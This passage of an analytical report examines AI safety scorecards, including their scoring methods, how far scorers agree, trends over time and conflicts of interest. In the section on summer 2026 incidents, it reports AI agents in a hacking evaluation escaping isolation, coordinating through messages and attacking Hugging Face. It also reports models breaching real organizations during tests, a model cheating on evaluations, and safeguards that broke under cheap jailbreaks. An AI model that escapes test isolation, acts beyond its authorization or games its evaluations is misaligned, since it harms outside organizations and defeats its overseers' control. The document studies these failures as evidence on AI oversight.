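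The strongest argument against using security as a blanket excuse for withholding information is that each of the three indicators was satisfied by at least one company. OpenAI and Microsoft described a secure research environment and controls on access, and Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk program. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security, but think other companies could safely disclose this much.

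The scorecards ask about the subject in different ways, with very different results.

| Assessment | Question about protecting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | Has the company published evidence of three security practices? | Average of 17% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Does the company disclose how it protects its model from theft? | 8 of 13 companies do |
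| SaferAI's ratings, December 2025 | What security measures does the framework contain? | Highest score 74% (Amazon) |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Is the company preparing to stop the most capable attackers? | Highest score 5% (Google DeepMind) |
| FLI AI Safety Index, July 2026 | No direct question | No score |

None of these results measures how hard it would be to steal a model. Amazon's 74% and Google DeepMind's 5% are each the best score in their column, and a reader who took either as a measure of actual security would badly misjudge the industry.

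### Large and small companies

Uneven documentation makes companies harder to compare. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. The members, which include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, may do more on safety. They can also afford more staff to write about it, and the commitments suit their business better than that of a company that mostly builds products on other developers' models.

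Rating only the safety frameworks, as SaferAI does, reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because writing a good framework also takes expertise. SaferAI helped G42 with its framework. A small company without such help could have similar practices and a much lower score.

Size is only part of the explanation, though, since Writer and AI21 Labs scored higher than Google on Stanford's index. A company can also document one part of its work very well and disclose almost nothing about another. IBM led Stanford's index but scored only 53% in the White House study, where it received no points for red-teaming or for protecting model weights.

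### Comparing China and the West

Comparing Chinese and Western companies is harder because Chinese companies respond more to regulation and make fewer voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary commitments or to follow draft laws and standards that aren't yet in force.

The FLI AI Safety Index gives its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation that separates binding national rules from local rules, recommended standards, drafts and policy statements, and explains how they work together. For instance, one recommended standard for generative AI carries no penalty of its own, but it sets out how to do the security assessment that a binding rule requires, and regulators use it to judge whether companies have complied. A reviewer who knew only that the standard was voluntary would underestimate its effect.

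This is better than expecting a company in Beijing to publish the same documents as one in San Francisco, but it can't fully solve the problem. A rule shows what a company is supposed to do, so giving credit for it still means inferring the company's conduct from a document, in this case the government's. Chinese companies may also file information with regulators that American companies would publish in a system card, so outsiders would see less of their safety work, however good it was.

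The guide contains little about the most extreme risks. The institute found no binding Chinese regulation or national standard that explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced AI or defines how to assess them. Regulation also can't explain why DeepSeek scored well below Z.ai and Alibaba, since all three operate under the same national laws.

Direct tests of the models avoid much of this difficulty. Alibaba and Z.ai took first place on two of the index's benchmark collections, which is a good reason not to treat sparse English-language documentation as proof that a product is unsafe.

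### The incidents of summer 2026

An incident in July 2026 provided a rough test of the scores. Between 11 and 13 July, days after the Future of Life Institute published its grades, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

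On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed or confirmed unauthorized actions by their models during tests between July and September.

Three of the scorecards had pointed to a closely related weakness. The Future of Life Institute had told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI had given companies very low scores for preventing scheming and loss of control. Stanford's index covers only disclosure, so it could hardly have included such a warning.

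The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted a similar incident in which an Alibaba agent acted without permission, but they credited the company with handling it properly.

But these warnings were general. None of the scorecards seems to have had an indicator for how well companies isolate a model during a test, which is what failed at OpenAI. Nearly every company also scored low, so a reader could have learned that the industry was weak at controlling its own models, but little about where the trouble would start.

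The scorecards' rankings look less reliable than their warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were the top four companies in both the July 2026 edition of the FLI AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch. Taken literally, these rankings would mean that companies with better scores have more incidents.

There are at least three other explanations. First, these companies have some of the most capable models, and a weaker model might have tried the same things and failed. They also run more tests. A company that never tests its models' hacking skills won't have a model escape from a hacking test, but skipping the test doesn't make the company safer. Finally, companies that disclose more will appear to have more incidents, and disclosure also raises their scores.

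What the public learns about a company's safety failures doesn't depend only on what the company discloses, because victims sometimes report incidents first. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An attack on a less alert target might have stayed secret for longer.

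A fair test would compare how often models of similar ability take unauthorized actions in the same number of tests, with every company reporting by the same rules. Outsiders don't know how many tests each company runs, so they can't calculate that rate, and the incidents are weak evidence about which of the companies is most careful. They are much better evidence that the top grades didn't mean a company had its models under control, which is consistent with the D+ that Anthropic and OpenAI got for existential safety.

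The Anthropic case also shows how far public information can lag behind events. The evaluations involved went back to April, and the institute collected evidence until 3 June, eight weeks before Anthropic disclosed the breaches. One of the models involved was Claude Opus 4.7, the flagship that the reviewers were grading, but they could not have taken the breaches into account.

### What other evidence would add

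Companies may have safety practices they have never made public, and surveys are the easiest way to learn about them. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial and governance ties to the outside groups that test their models, which a system card might leave out. But a survey answer is still the company's own account. The four companies that didn't reply in 2026 included all three that failed overall (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral), so the survey added least for the companies with the least public information.

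Companies could make some of this unnecessary by reporting on their own promises. Wang and colleagues praise a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on each. Outsiders can use it to see what to check, though Wang and colleagues don't treat it as proof that Anthropic has met its commitments. They suggest that future agreements require such a report, for example six months after companies sign.

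Whistleblowers can reveal conduct that a company is unlikely to report in a survey. For example, FLI's reviewers cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. Such evidence is valuable because it comes from people who saw the conduct, although an allegation may be wrong or one-sided. It is also incomplete, because a company with no public complaints may treat its staff well or may have frightened them into silence.

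Outside testers can check a released model without relying on the company's account of it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in July 2026, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four models to help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Under identical testing conditions, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

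This partly supports the scorecards, which generally rank Anthropic and OpenAI high and xAI low. Google DeepMind's result is surprising because its safeguards, like xAI's, were easy to break, although it had written far more about safety. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind 2.01 in July, about three times xAI's 0.65, and its reviewers were assessing Gemini 3.1 Pro. The institute grades many things besides safeguards, so its ranking may still be right overall, but a reader could not have predicted this result from it.

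Different tests can also favor different companies. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tracks how models behave as autonomous agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated to get a better score in 62.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A single grade for Google would hide these differences between models and tests.

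Without inside access, testers can't see how a company stores its weights, how it monitors models before release or whether its leaders ignore bad results. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. So far these are promises too, and SaferAI's experience with frameworks is a good reason to wait for the details.

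METR's work on the Hugging Face attack gives an idea of what such access could add. Its counts of agents and messages presumably come from OpenAI's internal records, and nobody could have gotten them from system cards. Auditors could also try to steal a company's model weights and then publish only whether the defenses met a stated standard. The public would learn far more from that result than from a policy, and attackers would get no instructions.

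An audit's value depends on its terms. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could keep a promise to hire auditors by choosing ones who lack the necessary expertise or independence. An auditor may also check only whether staff followed the company's procedures, and a model can still escape from a test even when they did. If the company can keep the findings confidential, the scorecards will have little new evidence beyond the fact that an audit took place.

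## Whether the scores are repeatable and comparable over time

Many readers use a scorecard to see which companies are getting better or worse. A changed score shows this only if other scorers would have given roughly the same result and the rules have stayed the same. Stanford's index seems to be the only one of the four that reports how often its scorers agree, and none has kept the same rules since its first edition.

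### Would other scorers agree?

| Scorecard | Who scores | What readers can check | Published measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Two team members, separately | The company's answer, the score and the reason for each indicator | 85% to 89% |
| FLI AI Safety Index | A panel of experts, whose grades the institute averages | The evidence, the average for each domain and some comments | None |
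| SaferAI's ratings | One researcher per domain, then two checkers | Quotes, a score and the reasoning for all 780 scores | None |
| AI Lab Watch | One person | The evidence and the scores | None, since there is only one scorer |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two Stanford scorers agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 decisions in 2023 and 85.3% of 1,400 decisions in 2024. Wan and colleagues report 89.4% agreement for 2025.

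These figures look a little better than they are, because two people who answer yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The final average score for 2025 was 41%. If both scorers had awarded points at random at that rate, they would have agreed on about 52% of the indicators (0.41² + 0.59²). Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is then about 0.78 for 2025 and, by the same calculation, about 0.68 for 2023. These are rough estimates, because the scorers may have awarded points at rates different from the final averages, but they indicate fairly good agreement and some improvement from 2023 to 2025.

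In 2025, the two scorers disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. Most of these differences would cancel out in the totals if each scorer was sometimes stricter, but if the same person was always stricter, the totals would be about 11 points apart. The scorers settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final scores are probably more reliable than either person's alone, but the difference between Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 is still too small to mean much. Wan and colleagues' paper lists Anthropic's score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, and Meta's as 31 and 28. The lower figures are presumably left over from an earlier round of scoring.

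The agreement rate also covers only the scoring, since both scorers read the same report on each company. It doesn't show whether another team would have found the same information or persuaded the company to add as much during the weeks of correspondence. That correspondence raised the average score by nearly 10 points in 2025, so it probably affects the scores more than any disagreement between the scorers.

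Bommasani and the Stanford team give points only for explicit statements, so that anyone could score a company again in the same way. For example, a company that trains a model on its own hardware has to say so, even if it thinks this is obvious. In the first two editions, however, the team usually rounded up when a company seemed to deserve half a point, and another team might have rounded down.

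SaferAI's published reasons make its scores easier to challenge, but a clear explanation for a score of 50% doesn't show that someone else would have chosen 50% rather than 25%. SaferAI's two checkers reviewed scores that a colleague had already written down, which probably made them more likely to agree. Without much work, SaferAI could test whether others would reach the same scores by asking an outsider to score a random tenth of the 780 items without seeing the existing scores.

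The Future of Life Institute's averages give readers the least information about how much reviewers agree. A company averages a C whether three reviewers all give it a C or their grades are a B, a C and a D.

### A rubric for grading safety frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests how experts could grade companies' policies and report their disagreements. The rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them.

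| Category | Criterion | What graders ask | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would it still work if some of its assumptions or safeguards failed? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Is the company able to do what it promises? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
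| Adherence | Compliance | Will the staff responsible follow it? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do they have the means and independence to follow it? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders tell what the company has promised, and why? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders check the framework and its use? | Expert review, implementation audits |

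Graders give the framework a letter from A to F on each criterion. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion, could be improved only marginally, and reflects company effort that clearly matches the stakes. An F means the framework completely fails the criterion and almost every part needs work.

Unlike SaferAI's ratings, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's rubric requires graders to judge whether a company's procedures would work and whether the company can carry them out. These questions are important, but graders are more likely to disagree about them. The three researchers accept that different graders may give inconsistent scores and that the middle grades may be hard to tell apart.

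They propose three ways to use the rubric:

- **A survey.** Independent experts grade each framework separately, ideally more than 20 of them. The organizers publish the average for each criterion and can add the variance, which measures how far apart the grades were, along with the experts' reasons.
- **A Delphi study.** The experts fill in the same survey, read anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can then change their grades. This takes longer, and some people may simply follow the best-known expert.
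- **An audit.** Auditors apply the rubric with access to confidential documents and staff. They learn much more, but they need the company's cooperation.

The FLI index is closest to the survey, but it has only a few reviewers for each domain and doesn't publish the variance in their scores. If a domain had 20 reviewers instead of five, the typical error from the choice of experts would be about half as large. Qualified reviewers are scarce, though, so publishing the variance is the more realistic improvement.

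A Delphi study would probably bring the grades closer together, but that could be because the experts learned something or because they gave in. Publishing the grades from before and after the workshop would help readers judge which. An audit would have the best evidence, but outsiders could not repeat it if that evidence stayed secret.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung advise against a single overall grade. A framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for everything else would average 2.86 on the Future of Life Institute's scale, a B-, even though it probably wouldn't work. For anyone who wants a total, they suggest multiplying each of the three category scores by a weight, then multiplying the results together. Like a geometric mean, this would penalize a very low score. But the weights would affect the ranking only if they were exponents, because as multipliers they change every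 company's total by the same factor.

### Stanford's averages of 37, 58 and 41

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Both changes are partly due to how the team ran the index. Stanford HAI announced the 2025 result under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline", and its *AI Index Report 2026* also describes a decline in 2025 after an improvement the year before.

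In 2024, the team kept the 100 indicators and the standard for earning each point, but companies now wrote their own reports. According to Bommasani and colleagues, information that companies newly disclosed while taking part in the index added 14.2 points to the average. Without it, the average would have been about 44, so it accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise.

These were real disclosures, because anyone could now read them. AI21 Labs gained 50 points in about six months for the same model, Jurassic-2, by publishing far more about it. OpenAI, also scored on the same model as before, gained one point. But the rise doesn't show that companies had become more open in general, since they gave much of the new information in answer to Stanford's questions.

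Companies new to the index in 2024 averaged only about a point below those scored before. If the 2023 scores had embarrassed companies into improving, the returning companies should have been well ahead. An earlier study of face recognition systems, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, did find such a gap. The three systems that researchers had already tested improved a lot within a year, while two others had problems as large as the first three had at the start. The lack of a gap in the Stanford index suggests that the new way of collecting information mattered more than having been scored before, although the newcomers could also have learned from the 2023 results.

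For 2025, the team scored a different set of companies, kept only nine indicators unchanged, and adapted another 36 from old ones. The table shows how the averages change for the same set of companies.

| Companies included | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition (10, 14 and 13) | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The six in all three editions | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| The nine in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55 | 49 |
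| The seven that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 56 | 54 |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell by 6. The other 11 points came from changes in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63, while the four that replaced them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

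Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, didn't write their own reports in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. The average for the other seven fell by only 2 points. Wan and colleagues write that scores fell back to their 2023 level, but the six companies in all three editions averaged 7 points more in 2025 than in 2023.

An average can also hide what happened to most companies. Of the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, five scored lower in 2025. Their median fell from 56 to 41, and the average held up only because IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The scores support the claim that large developers such as Meta and OpenAI became less open, but only weakly support the claim that transparency fell by 17 points across the industry.

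Even for the same companies, changes in the scores reflect both changes in disclosure and changes in the questions. Many of the new questions were harder, as Stanford CRFM notes on the index's website, while others were easier. Writer and IBM benefited from the new rule on missing information, so some of their improvement may not reflect greater openness.

### Disclosures that disappeared

The best evidence of a real decline is information that a company disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues found several examples.

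| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Computation and energy used in training | 6 × 10²³ operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kWh | No figures |
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Who provided the computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
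| Meta | What the model should and shouldn't do | Lists of prohibited subjects | No similar list |

OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and a harder question can't explain that change. AI21 Labs replaced its environmental figures with a much less informative statement that its providers have sustainability programs.

In each case, though, the company had also changed its flagship model. AI21 Labs declined to give the figures for Jamba 1.6 that it had given for Jurassic-2, though it didn't retract the earlier ones. It was still less open about its main product. The change of model matters more for Mistral, which lost the point for open weights because its flagship was the open Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed Mistral Medium 3 in 2025. Whether Mistral had become less open depends on whether Medium 3 was the right model to compare.

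A company can give a less precise answer without its score changing, because the scoring is yes-or-no. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had used 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025, it gave a total of about 1,500 chips for its new model and a rough split between the two suppliers.

Wan and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such losses were. A small but fair count of the losses could be made using the nine unchanged indicators.

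### SaferAI's change of scale

SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 ratings are even harder to compare, because SaferAI switched from a five-point scale to percentages and narrowed its evidence to safety frameworks at the same time.

Converting the old scores into percentages wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones. Suppose a company had scored 1.7 out of 5 in 2024 and 34% in 2025. Both are the same share of the maximum, but the company might have earned much of the 2024 score with research papers that no longer counted in 2025. Its framework could therefore have improved a lot without raising the score.

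During the 2025 assessment, xAI and Google DeepMind got lower scores for their rewritten frameworks. These drops are much better evidence of a change in the text, because the same team scored both versions on the same indicators.

### xAI's fall from fourth to seventh

The Future of Life Institute has changed its index more gradually. Between December 2025 and July 2026, it kept all 35 indicators and added two on current harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use. It also added Mistral and a new reviewer. Axios reported that xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh.

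The table adds the scores that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The change in rank depends partly on other companies' scores. If xAI had kept its score of 1.17, it would still have dropped to fifth, because Meta improved. Ranks in this part of the list also change easily because the scores are close. In December, less than 0.2 points separated fourth place from eighth.

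But xAI's own score fell by 0.52, which is a lot on this scale. The two new indicators can't explain much of that drop, because they belong to the current harms domain, where xAI already had an F in December. An F appears to mean an average below 0.7, and each domain makes up a sixth of the total, so a worse result there could have lowered xAI's score by at most 0.12. For the same reason, the sexualized images people made with Grok could hardly have lowered its total.

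A larger part of the fall, about 0.17 points, came from information sharing, where xAI went from a C to a D. The institute's survey counts toward this domain, and xAI answered it in December but not in July, while Meta did the opposite. Not answering may also have lowered xAI's grades in other domains, since reviewers use the answers there.

*AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the December edition was the first in which five leading companies took part in the survey. Some of the rise in scores since July 2025 could therefore come from better evidence about what companies were already doing.

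The rest of xAI's fall, at least about 0.2 points, came from the other four domains. For example, its safety framework grade fell from a D+ to a D. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no tests of whether its models could do AI research. The published grades don't show whether these serious failings were new or whether the reviewers had become stricter about them.

A strict reviewer affects all the companies in an edition, so the ranking may hardly change, but a change of reviewers can shift scores between editions. If one of seven reviewers were replaced by someone who consistently graded a full letter lower, every company not already at the lowest grade would lose about 0.14 points. The top three companies' scores barely changed in July, so the panel probably didn't become stricter in general, though it could still have become stricter with companies that publish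 little.

DeepSeek's score on the FLI AI Safety Index rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47 within a year. It seems unlikely that the company became much more careful and then much less so in that time. The reviewers may have given more credit for Chinese regulation in December. Whatever the reason, a half-point change near the bottom of the index isn't strong evidence that a company's conduct changed. xAI probably did get worse in some ways, and it certainly told the institute less, but its three-place fall suggests a bigger decline than the evidence supports.

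### How to make a trend credible

The simplest way to make scores comparable over time is to keep a core set of indicators the same in every edition and score it separately. Everything else could change. Stanford already has nine such indicators and publishes every point, so it could report this score now. But nine is too few to represent the whole index, so the next edition should keep many more unchanged.

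The questions in a fixed core become useless once nearly every company can answer them, and companies may learn to satisfy the wording without revealing much. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index, which compares countries' living standards, is still widely trusted although its makers changed it several times in the 1990s and 2000s. They are right that an index can survive new rules, but readers still need a way to tell how much of a change in scores comes from the rules and how much from changes in the world.

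The Stanford team could do that by scoring its 2024 reports on the 2025 versions of the 45 indicators it kept or adapted. For the nine companies in both editions, this would mean 405 decisions, less than a third of the work for the full index. The team couldn't fairly include the 55 new indicators, because nobody had asked companies those questions in 2024. Some of the adapted indicators would also need care, since a company might have given more detail in 2024 if asked for it.

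Comparing scores over time would be easiest for SaferAI, because companies' old frameworks don't change. SaferAI could score Anthropic's 2024 policy and its latest one on the same 65 indicators. If the same people scored both, any difference in the scores would come from the text.

The Future of Life Institute would have to test its reviewers as well as its indicators. It could ask the current panel to regrade a few companies using the grading sheets from the previous edition. If the reviewers again gave xAI's December evidence about 1.17, the later fall in its score would look much more like a change at the company, whereas a grade of 0.8 would mean that most of the fall came from the panel.

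## Who runs the scorecards and how companies respond

Outsiders run all four scorecards, though some of them campaign for stricter AI rules, and some have advised, worked for or later joined a company that their project scores. Companies also influence the results, because those that put more effort into responding tend to score higher.

### The Future of Life Institute's own causes

The Future of Life Institute has the most obvious policy interest of the four scorecard publishers. Axios notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI. When it released the July 2026 grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

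Elon Musk, an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, also has a stake in the results. He gave the institute $10 million for safety research in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. The company's F shows no sign of favorable treatment.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own activities: whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organized in October 2025. The statement's signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable.

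Answering a survey makes a company more open, so giving credit for it is reasonable. Endorsing the statement mainly shows that a company agrees with the institute. A company could oppose a ban and still test its models carefully. Someone who thinks nobody can control superintelligence might reply that trying to build it is the most dangerous practice.

Neither indicator can change a score much. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A+ on one of them would add about 0.07 points to a company's total. That is still enough to change the order of two companies with close scores, such as xAI and Meta in December 2025, when xAI led narrowly, or Z.ai and Alibaba in July 2026, when Z.ai did. In both cases, only the company in front had answered the survey. The survey did not affect the order of the top four in July, since all of them answered.

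The main safeguard is that the grades come from outside experts, chosen partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. The Future of Life Institute also says that its staff searched for evidence on every company in the same way. But the institute picks the indicators and the panel, and a reviewer with no ties to a company can have strong views about it. For example, one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, has a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator is how companies lobby on such regulation. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether she graded the domain that includes this indicator.

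The institute could remove some of the doubt by reporting survey answers and endorsements separately, outside the evidence that reviewers grade.

### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework and then ranked it third of twelve companies. There is little sign that this involvement made SaferAI's scoring generous, since G42 got 24% overall and less than 25% in three of the four domains.

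A more likely problem is that SaferAI knew what would score well under its own standard, so its advice probably raised G42's score more than equally good advice from someone else would have. G42's 90% for security thresholds also counts toward the peer ceiling, so part of SaferAI's evidence that better frameworks are feasible comes from a document it helped write. However, G42 had to agree to publish the commitments in that document.

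Readers can check G42's scores against the quotes and reasoning that Stelling and colleagues publish. But the people who reviewed the scores before publication also work for SaferAI. It would be better to have an outsider score G42, or to list the company separately from the ranking.

AI Lab Watch was simpler. Stein-Perlman was open about his views, but nobody else had to approve his scores.

### The Stanford author who joined Google

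Kevin Klyman, a lead author on Stanford's 2025 index, joined Google in October 2025, two months before the index came out. Wan and colleagues say that all the scores were final before he joined, that he had no part in the project afterwards and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

These are sensible safeguards, but the paper's timeline leaves it unclear when the scores became final. It lists September to December 2025 for finalizing the scores, checking the reports with companies and publishing the results. The scores may well have been final by the end of September, but a dated record of every change to Google's scores would show when those were final. People also usually discuss a job before they start it, and companies were contesting their scores in August and September.

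There is no sign that Google benefited. It scored 41, six points less than in 2024, and two people scored each indicator separately.

Such moves are becoming more common. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser who recently joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in a related field. Scorecards depend on people with the same skills, so the people who write them will probably keep getting job offers from AI companies.

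The Stanford team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index discloses its members' industry ties. Percy Liang was a consultant to Microsoft until 2023 and co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open models. Shayne Longpre worked at Google in 2022 and on projects connected to BigCode in 2023. BigCode and its partners, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, came first in the 2024 index with 85 points. The 2024 conflict-of-interest statement covers the authors' jobs but not who funds the index.

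Bommasani also helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that signed it scored an average of 11 points higher on the 2025 index than those that didn't, but Wan and colleagues say the code was too recent to have affected how much companies disclosed.

### How taking part affects a score

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the Stanford team compiled averaged 25. Part of the gap arises because companies can report facts that outsiders would struggle to find, but Wan and colleagues suggest that companies willing to write a report may also be more open to begin with.

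To test this, the team looked at six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as open weights or terms of use, which it could find without a company's help. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

That gap looks fairly small, but all thirteen companies earned the points for terms of use and for a log of changes to the model. On the other four indicators, the companies that wrote reports averaged 2.6 points and the rest averaged 1.5. That is about 1.7 times as many points, even where effort should have mattered little, compared with about 2.2 times as many on the whole index. General openness probably explains a good part of the difference, though four indicators are too few to say how much.

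Companies that write their own reports seem to gain the most on the upstream indicators, which cover data and computing power. On 59% of these indicators, only those companies earned a point, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. IBM alone could account for much of this gap, because it earned every upstream point.

Writing a report doesn't guarantee a high score. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI each wrote one and averaged 36.5, while Anthropic scored 46 without one. Anthropic and DeepSeek both responded to the team's draft and averaged 39, more than twice the 18 averaged by the four companies that neither wrote a report nor responded.

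Companies that put effort into the index do become somewhat more open, because anyone can use the information they publish. But their scores are weaker evidence of how open they would be without the index's hundred questions. The Stanford team could show both levels of openness by publishing each company's score before and after it contributes information.

### Do scorecards change what companies do?

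The best evidence that companies respond to scorecards is the new information they disclosed for the 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Bommasani and colleagues counted 233 pieces of new information, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. AI21 Labs published the first model card for its flagship model, and Writer disclosed that training its model had used 812 megawatt-hours of energy. It is unusually clear that the index prompted these disclosures, because companies made them in answer to Stanford's questions or by updating their documents during the process.

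These disclosures raised the average score by 14.2 points, so roughly one in seven earned no point. Not all of the disclosures were important. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it had withdrawn because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

This shows that companies will answer some questions when a respected university asks, but not that they will pay data workers more or test their models better. Wan and colleagues say that some companies set up internal processes for preparing their reports, which is the closest thing to a change in conduct.

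The effect also faded. Half as many companies took part in 2025, and most of those rated in both years scored lower, although the new questions explain some of the drop.

The weakened pause pledges are stronger evidence against the scorecards' influence. Four leading developers weakened their promises to stop development if their safeguards fell short, even though SaferAI was already scoring companies on this. Anthropic dropped a major promise in February 2026, two months after ranking first in both SaferAI's ratings and the FLI index, and FLI's next grade for Anthropic's safety framework was higher.

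Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He said more than half of them now answer it, after showing almost no interest at first. That is progress since the first edition, but participation has not grown lately, as five companies answered in December 2025 and five in July 2026. Answering a survey is also a small step compared with changing how a company develops its models.

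No company seems to have publicly credited a scorecard with a change in how it builds or tests its models. But some told the Stanford team in 2024 that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) suggests that businesses use the index to prepare questions for AI suppliers. This pressure probably matters more to IBM than to a company whose users mostly want a free chatbot.

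Scorecards may have more influence through lawmakers. Wan and colleagues say that the first Stanford index influenced the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. This is the team's own account, but it is plausible, since lawmakers need specific questions to put in a law.

A better test would be to ask people inside the companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's 2022 study of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which scored 26 technology and telecommunications companies on free expression and privacy. Kogen read the project's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had a clear influence. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of the AI scorecards.

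### Companies' objections

Mistral, which came last on the July 2026 FLI index, said the method didn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It told Axios that the index penalizes open-source work. Businesses that download an open model can choose their own safety controls. Mistral argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide privately what is safe for everyone.

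Mistral is right about some of the index. For example, one indicator is whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning (further training). A developer can hardly do this once anyone can download the model.

But most of the 37 indicators don't depend on whether a model is open. Mistral could publish a full safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models. It could also have answered the survey. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had asked it to do so "many, many times". Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and they led two of the four benchmark collections on which Mistral came last.

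Companies have raised similar objections to Stanford's index. In 2024, several wanted some indicators marked "Not Applicable" because of their business models, but the yes-or-no scoring didn't allow it. One company declined to take part in 2025 because it thought this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. That objection isn't very convincing, since the three highest scorers that year all sell mainly to businesses.

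### What the new laws change

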